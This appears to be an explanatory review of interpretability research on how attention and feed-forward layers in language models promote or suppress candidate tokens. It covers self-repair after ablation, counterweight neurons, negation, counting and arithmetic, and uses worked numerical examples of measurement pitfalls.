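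Yang and colleagues imitated DPO without training by changing the coefficients of 55% of neurons by only 1%, weakening toxic writes and strengthening opposing ones. This matched or beat DPO's reduction in toxicity in all four models, although the text resembled the reference continuations somewhat less. Preference training can evidently reduce toxicity both by weakening writes that promote it and by strengthening writes that oppose it. But DPO explicitly rewards a model for making some continuations less likely, so the opposing writes it strengthens are not good evidence about ordinary next-token prediction.

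### Late layers that lower the leading token

In ablation experiments, researchers instead remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative, and measure how much worse the model does. McGrath and colleagues found that removing a component that directly adds, say, 2 to a token's logit usually lowers the logit by less than 2, even though later layers may also have relied on the component's output.

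Researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, a method called resample ablation. They measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top token before and after the replacement.

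When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that had promoted the top token, a later attention layer often promoted the token more than before. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, also lowered it less.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the attention layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later compensation. Nearly all of that compensation came from feed-forward layers suppressing the token less.

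Feed-forward layers that lower the leading token's score seem to contradict the 2022 conclusion that these layers mainly promote tokens, though they fit its exception, the strongly negative scores in GPT-2's last layers. But McGrath and colleagues measured the token the model finally predicted, so these layers were not eliminating a competing token. The same layers might eliminate a token that attention had wrongly put in the lead, but the experiment did not measure tokens other than the final prediction.

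The finding may also depend on the model or the task. In the five models where Oskin added up each layer's contribution, the last feed-forward layers contributed almost all of the predicted token's logit. On factual prompts, attention can bring in much of the answer from earlier words, so later layers have more to counteract.

### Self-repair in single neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same compensation in ordinary text and with smaller ablations. They removed single attention heads from models including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens of training text, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They define self-repair as this change minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3.

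Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. After a head was removed, later components might make up for almost none of its contribution at one token and more than all of it at another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair is a side effect of the final normalization, which enlarges the remaining logits when a removal shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. It hardly helps the prediction, because the logits of rival tokens grow too. Suppose, as an invented example, that the top token has a logit of 15 and its rival 14, and that a head contributes 0.5 to the top token alone. If removing the head makes normalization enlarge the logits by 2%, the top token's logit falls by only 0.21,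 to 14.79, but the rival's rises to 14.28. The lead is then 0.51, compared with 0.50 without any repair.

Another part comes from neurons that partly cancelled the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and describe a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that adds $-0.7x$ in response. Removing the first also removes that response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Pythia-160M, they examined the tokens where the last feed-forward layer compensated most for the removal of one attention head. The neuron that compensated most usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less once the head was removed.

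Yet the last layer as a whole almost always raised the correct token at those positions, often by a lot. A feed-forward layer can promote a token overall while some of its neurons suppress it, a pattern also found in the 2022 scores.

A few neurons can do much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

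### Counterweights in the intact model

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the components behind "repair" were already counteracting the signal before it was removed, rather than switching on in response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu point out that removing a component tests only one alternative value. This can't distinguish a neuron that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input, so they varied the signal gradually.

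They gave four instruction-tuned models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and asked whether each was true or false. In every model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers set these neurons to a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for their normal value, −1 for their value on the opposite statement and 0 for the midpoint. At each dose, they measured how much a later component supported the right answer. The result was close to a straight line:

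$$c(\lambda) = b + g\lambda$$

Here $c(\lambda)$ is the later component's contribution, $b$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $g$ is how strongly the component follows the core. The component is a counterweight if $g$ is negative, since it then opposes the core's signal, and a relay if $g$ is positive.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B that promotes "wrong". In the unmodified model, it worked against the right answer by 2.1 logits, summed over the true and the false statement. When the core neurons took their values from the opposite statement, it supported the right answer by 1.1 logits. A straight line through these two points has $b = -0.5$ and $g = -1.6$. The neuron opposes whatever the core signals, which is why it seems to rescue the answer when the core fails.

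Of 81 later components, 68 followed such a line, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. The response strength, $|g|$, tended to be larger in components whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core neurons write, as expected if the connection exists before any ablation. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked, probably because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector the way removing a head does.

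The evidence is good for this task, but it covers only one kind of question and one position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose top or bottom tokens relate to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. Still, this proportional response resembles the damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced to closed gates, where a layer reduces part of its input whether or not that part is correct.

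### What compensation means for removal tests

A counterweight can lower a trailing token's score and still make that token more likely to be predicted. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of "dog", another adds 2 to the score of "cow", and a later counterweight removes 40% of both. "Cow" loses 0.8 but "dog" loses 1.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6.

| | dog | cow | Lead of "dog" |
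|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | +3.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| Counterweight | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If we remove the promoter of "dog", the counterweight also stops lowering that token's logit, so the logit falls by 1.8 instead of 3. The removal therefore understates the promoter's contribution by 40%. If we instead remove the counterweight, the logit of "dog" rises by 1.2 and that of "cow" by only 0.8, so the counterweight had been narrowing the lead of "dog" over "cow". Someone who measured only the logit of "cow" could wrongly conclude that the counterweight was suppressing a rival of "dog".

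Removing a real suppressor of "cow" would also look less effective than it is, because the counterweight would cancel 40% of the increase. We could still compare tests of promoters and suppressors if compensation always cancelled the same fraction, but Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that the fraction varies a lot. It also depends on depth, since only normalization can compensate for removing components in the last layer. Some of the difference Oskin found between removing promoters of the winner and removing suppressors of the loser could therefore reflect which components later layers compensated for.

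The effect of removing a neuron also depends on the value that replaces its coefficient. Suppose a core neuron's coefficient is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so that 2 is neutral. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which makes the neuron signal "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's normal signal. Ahmad and colleagues note that average and resampled values also produce a different dose for each pair.

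Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalization fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which would limit some of these problems. To separate promotion from elimination, an experiment would also have to track the winning token, its strongest rival and a third token for reference, both with later layers held fixed and with them free to change. McGrath and colleagues tracked only the top token, Rushing and Nanda only the correct one, and Ahmad and colleagues only the difference between the two answers. Their results show that later components counteract what earlier ones write, but not how often this changes which token wins.

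## Promotion and suppression in particular tasks

In ordinary text, the tokens a model should avoid are often unclear. Some researchers therefore study tasks where they know the right answer and the likely wrong ones in advance, so they can track both through the layers. In most of these studies, feed-forward layers mainly promote answers, and any suppression starts in attention. The main exception is counting, where late feed-forward layers favor wrong answers. However, several of the measures can't distinguish lowering one token's score from raising another's.

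### Listing answers without repeating them

After "List three cities from China: 1. Beijing 2.", a model has to name another Chinese city without repeating "Beijing", even though "Beijing" still answers the question. It could recall a different city at each step, or it could promote all the cities and then suppress those already listed. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found evidence that models promote first and suppress afterward. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for cities in a country, songs by an artist and movies with an actor, and kept only the lists with three correct answers, which left 116 to 1,285 lists for each model and topic.

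The researchers applied the unembedding to every attention and feed-forward output at the position where the next answer starts. In the middle layers, attention mainly raises the score of the subject, "China", which brings information about it to that position. From the middle layers on, the feed-forward layers raise the scores of all three answers, whether or not the model has already given them, and much more strongly than attention does. From about layer 28 of 32, attention gives negative scores to earlier answers, and the feed-forward scores for those answers drop at the same depth. In the last few layers, both raise the scores of the answers again, especially the new ones.

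Information that "Beijing" is already on the list can reach the feed-forward layers only through attention. When Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers, the late feed-forward layers gave those answers higher scores than they did with normal attention. The feed-forward layers therefore add to the suppression that attention starts.

The same test showed that feed-forward layers also use earlier answers to recall new ones. With normal attention to "Beijing", they gave higher scores to cities not yet on the list, though the subject had a larger effect on these scores. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses its earlier work, since it had already promoted all the answers when it predicted the first one.

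The blocking test can give a negative result even when feed-forward layers give earlier answers positive scores. If they add 3 to the logit of "Beijing" normally and 5 when attention can't reach the earlier "Beijing", the difference is −2, but they promote the word in both cases. Yan and Jia describe the direct feed-forward scores as consistently positive for all three answers, so much of the feed-forward "suppression" is probably weaker promotion.

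This is the opposite of damping. If attention lowered "Beijing", a damping layer would partly raise it again, but here the feed-forward layers lower it further. Yan and Jia did get a result that looks like damping in another test. When they blocked the last position's attention to itself, late feed-forward layers raised the subject and all three answers more than usual, and raised the answer due next the most. They interpret this as a backup mechanism, but layers that normally counteract part of attention's output would behave the same way.

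### Negated concepts and forbidden words

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes suitable answers, such as "dog". The dataset has 162 questions in four phrasings each, and every negated prompt has an affirmative counterpart.

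Six models with about 7 billion parameters gave the right answer the higher probability on 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts but on only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Late attention layers cause many of the errors by promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". When the researchers stopped these layers from attending to any tokens except the first and current ones, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B.

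Attention in the middle layers handles negation better. For "not gas", it promotes "solid", and for "not in Asia", it promotes "America". A language model checked the tokens that these attention outputs promoted and suppressed most. For prompts containing "not Y", it found a promoted token that fit "not Y" in over 80% of cases and a suppressed token related to Y in over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both suppression and construction (promoting what fits "not Y"), but rely more on construction. The percentages are hard to compare, though, because many more tokens fit "not Europe" than "Europe", so a match for "not Europe" is more likely to occur by chance.

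These figures describe attention. There is less evidence about feed-forward layers, and it comes only from Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and colleagues looked for feed-forward layers that favored the right answer over the wrong one more strongly on negated prompts than on affirmative ones. They found such layers roughly between layers 17 and 25 and used a sparse autoencoder to split their outputs into features. On prompts about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promotes "Windows" and ".exe". On prompts about places not in Asia, another promotes "England", "London" and "USA".

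The tokens these features lowered most were mostly uninterpretable, which supports promotion over suppression. The selection did not favor promoting features, since a feature that only lowered the wrong answer could have scored just as high. But the researchers examined only about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable promoting features for eight of them. For the rest, they could not interpret the features, or the autoencoder failed to capture the part of the output that mattered. Suppression could still play a role in those cases.

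Forbidding a word is a harder test because the forbidden word is also the best answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France, with an instruction not to use the expected word. On prompts where the word's probability was at least 80% without the instruction, the model still used it in 44% of samples. The instruction reduced the word's probability from 0.93 to 0.22 on average when the model avoided the word, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it used the word.

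Feed-forward layers raised the forbidden word's logit even when the model obeyed, while attention lowered it only slightly. The word wasn't produced because other words ended up with higher logits. Individual attention outputs also had small effects when patched. Replacing the final layer's stream with the one from a run without the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed, while replacing any single attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The study didn't patch feed-forward outputs, so it doesn't show how much of the instruction's effect they carry.

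### Late layers that favor a wrong count

Counting tasks provide the best-known evidence that feed-forward layers suppress a correct answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the base models did little better than guessing. Yet a linear classifier could read the correct count from the residual stream at the end of the word, with over 80% accuracy in most layers. It could do so even when the model then answered incorrectly.

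To find out where the model comes to favor a wrong answer over the correct one, the researchers applied the unembedding before and after each late component. Each time, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the model's wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points each component added to this gap.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate feed-forward layer | 4 | almost none |
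| Final attention layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Final feed-forward layer | 8 | 7.5 |

In Qwen, the feed-forward layers account for a little over half of the increase, and in LLaMA the final one accounts for nearly all of it. Datta and colleagues call these components "negative circuits" because they reduce the probability of the correct answer. They found similar patterns in larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in models trained to follow instructions.

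But the gap also grows when a layer promotes the wrong answer, even if the correct answer's logit stays the same. Qwen2.5-3B predicts "1" for nearly every word, so the simplest explanation is that its last layers promote "1" regardless of the correct count. If so, the same layers would help on words where the correct count is 1, but the analysis covers only wrong answers.

Looking only at wrong answers can also make a layer appear to suppress the correct answer. Suppose a model is evenly split between 1, 2 and 3 before its last layer, and this layer favors one of them at random. The last layer will then have favored the wrong answer over the correct one every time the model is wrong, and the correct answer over the others every time it is right. LLaMA-3.2-3B spreads its answers almost evenly over the three counts, so some of its 7.5 points could come from selecting only wrong answers.

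A similar study of repeated words suggests that feed-forward layers can write a default answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave models a list containing "apple" ten times and asked for the count. Llama-3.2-1B output 8 and Llama-3.2-3B output 14, although a linear probe could read the correct count almost perfectly from both models' residual streams.

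In the 1B model, one late feed-forward layer changed the top-ranked number in the residual stream from 12 to 8 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 words. For the ten-word list, this replaced one wrong answer with another. The correct answer stayed among the top five tokens but never ranked first at this point.

If the layer had only suppressed a correct answer that would otherwise win, removing its output should have restored that answer. Instead, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and changed its answer to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. The default answer doesn't seem to depend on this layer alone.

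The intervention worked better in the 3B model. Venkatesh replaced a late feed-forward layer's output with its average output on lists of ten different words. This moved the margin toward the correct answer by 1.9 to 5.9 logits. The model then counted lists of 8, 9 and 11 words correctly, but its answer for ten words was still wrong, changing from 14 to 11.

With spaces between the words, the layer favored the wrong answer over the right one by 1.75 logits. With commas, it favored the right answer by 4.1, and the model counted correctly. So the layer doesn't suppress correct counts in general. These are again differences between two answers' logits, so they don't show which logit the layer changed.

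### Choosing between "short" and "long"

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports the main test in which researchers expected suppression by late feed-forward layers and didn't find it. Qwen3-4B had to classify goals as short-term (such as cooking dinner for the family) or long-term (such as becoming a top chef in the city). Patching between prompts with different answers showed that attention in layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 did most to favor the right answer. Feed-forward layers 27, 28 and 31 then reinforced it.

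At the four main attention layers, patching raised the log probability of the right answer more than four times as much as it lowered the log probability of the wrong answer. The main feed-forward layers showed a smaller imbalance in the same direction. The study interprets this as promotion with little suppression.

The softmax can produce such an imbalance by itself. Suppose only two answers matter and the wrong one has a probability of 90% before patching. The table shows what happens if a patch raises the right answer's logit by 1.

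| Answer | Before | After | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 23% | +0.84 |
| Wrong | 90% | 77% | −0.16 |

The right answer's log probability rises about five times as much as the wrong answer's falls. But lowering the wrong answer's logit by 1 would produce the same two changes. The patching results therefore show that these feed-forward layers favor the right answer, but not whether they promote it or suppress the wrong one.

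This could also explain the observation behind the original conjecture. When the researchers patched the whole stream at successively later layers, the right answer's log probability rose first and the wrong answer's fell later. Once the right answer has a probability of 90%, raising its logit by another 1 increases its log probability by only 0.07 and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.93. The wrong answer's log probability should therefore drop late even if no layer specifically suppresses it. However, this doesn't explain why the drop came later for "short" than for "long".

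The last feed-forward layer was an exception. Its output made "short" less likely when "short" was correct and more likely when "long" was correct. It worked against the right answer in both cases, as late feed-forward layers did in the experiments on compensation after ablation.

### Arithmetic and factual recall

Arithmetic shows how promotion can select one answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues that describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in a problem, and some promote a set of possible results. For 68 + 74, one hypothetical neuron might promote numbers from 130 to 150, another numbers from 140 to 160, and a third numbers that end in 2. If each adds 1 to the logits of its numbers, the correct result, 142, gains 3 and every other number gains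 at most 2. The wrong results lose probability even though no neuron lowers their logits.

Measurements of real models fit this account. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that the model could still solve 80% of addition prompts when all but about 1% of neurons were held at their average values. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 mostly wrote the correct answer directly to the logits.

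The same study also shows that average logit differences can mislead. Fixing some neurons at their average values increased the correct answer's average lead but reduced accuracy. The study suggests this happened because the change helped some prompts a lot and others not at all. For example, if the correct answer's leads on three prompts change from 1, 1 and 1 to 8, −0.5 and −0.5, the average more than doubles while accuracy falls from 100% to 33%.

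Attention has to combine the numbers before feed-forward layers can produce a result. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), replacing the outputs of certain attention layers with those from another problem made the other problem's result much more likely. Models may produce memorized answers differently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that, on data Qwen2.5-Math had probably seen in training, its feed-forward layers strongly promoted the answer token well before the end of the network. In the LLaMA and OLMo models used for comparison, the answer emerged only in the last few layers.

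Attention and feed-forward layers have similar roles when a fact depends on a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that attention carries the year to the last position, where upper feed-forward layers favor the answer that fits it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that removing feed-forward layers had a more distinct effect on factual answers than removing attention layers. Both papers measured how much the layers contribute to an answer without separating promotion of that answer from suppression of the alternatives.

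When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, late layers can raise the logits of both the true answer and the one in the prompt. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B supplied about half of each answer's final logit. The layer added to the losing answer's logit instead of lowering it, although these raw logits may include an offset shared by all tokens.

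Models can answer factual questions wrongly because they promote the right answer too little. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 500 questions each. In many of the failures, the correct answer was readable in intermediate layers, but the model output another token. They then changed the final stream so that the correct answer's support matched the median for questions the model answered correctly. In most of the models, this made the correct answer's first token rank first in more than half of the failures.

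The intervention shows that more support would have been enough, but not why it was missing, because an answer that earlier layers had suppressed would recover in the same way. A second experiment better indicates where the support comes from. Ruscio and Thompson took questions that the model answered correctly in one phrasing but not in another, and copied activations from the first phrasing into the second. The outputs of late feed-forward layers transferred support for the right answer more consistently than those of late attention layers.

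### When models suppress a strong candidate

Four of the tasks include a token that is already a strong candidate but that the model has to avoid. Suppression might appear mainly in such cases, though not all four tasks show it.

| Task | Strong token to avoid | In the prompt? | Attention | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing answers | an earlier answer | yes | lowers it in late layers | promote it, but less in late layers |
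| Forbidden words | the forbidden word | yes | lowers it slightly | promote it |
| Negation | "bird" for an animal that cannot fly | no | promotes it in late layers | promote suitable alternatives |
| Counting letters | a default count such as "1" | no | favors it in Qwen | favor it |

A token can evidently be strong and unsuitable without being suppressed. Whether it appears in the prompt seems to matter more. Attention can find a word already in the text and lower its score, and feed-forward layers can then add to that suppression, as they do in lists. The negation study also fits this pattern. When the prompt mentions Europe, the suppressed tokens include "europe", "european" and "Europeans", all forms of a word that attention can find in the prompt.

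If a wrong answer isn't in the prompt, the model may have to rely on promoting another token. Suppression neurons could in principle make an unmentioned answer less likely, since they act on whole sets of tokens, such as years. But the studies in the table analyzed attention and feed-forward outputs or autoencoder features, so they could have missed a few neurons of this kind. The pattern also comes from only four tasks, with different models. A better test would use the same model and measure to compare equally strong wrong answers that do and do not appear in the prompt.

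Differences in method explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Patching compares two prompts, so it can't detect anything a layer does equally in both. If a final layer raised the logit for "1" by 2 for every word, reading its output through the unembedding would reveal the increase, but copying that output from one word's prompt to another's would change nothing. This may be why Datta and colleagues found weaker evidence of late suppression with patching than with intermediate readings. The goal-classification study relied on patching, so it could also have missed a fixed increase in the logit for "short" or "long".

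Blocking attention to a word in the text shows only how feed-forward outputs depend on that word, so it misses a default that doesn't depend on it. It can also make reduced promotion look like suppression. A layer could therefore appear to promote a token in one test and suppress it in another without contradiction. For example, suppose a feed-forward layer adds 5 to the logit of "Beijing" when attention to the word is blocked and 3 when it isn't. A direct reading of the layer's output would show promotion, but the blocking test would show suppression.
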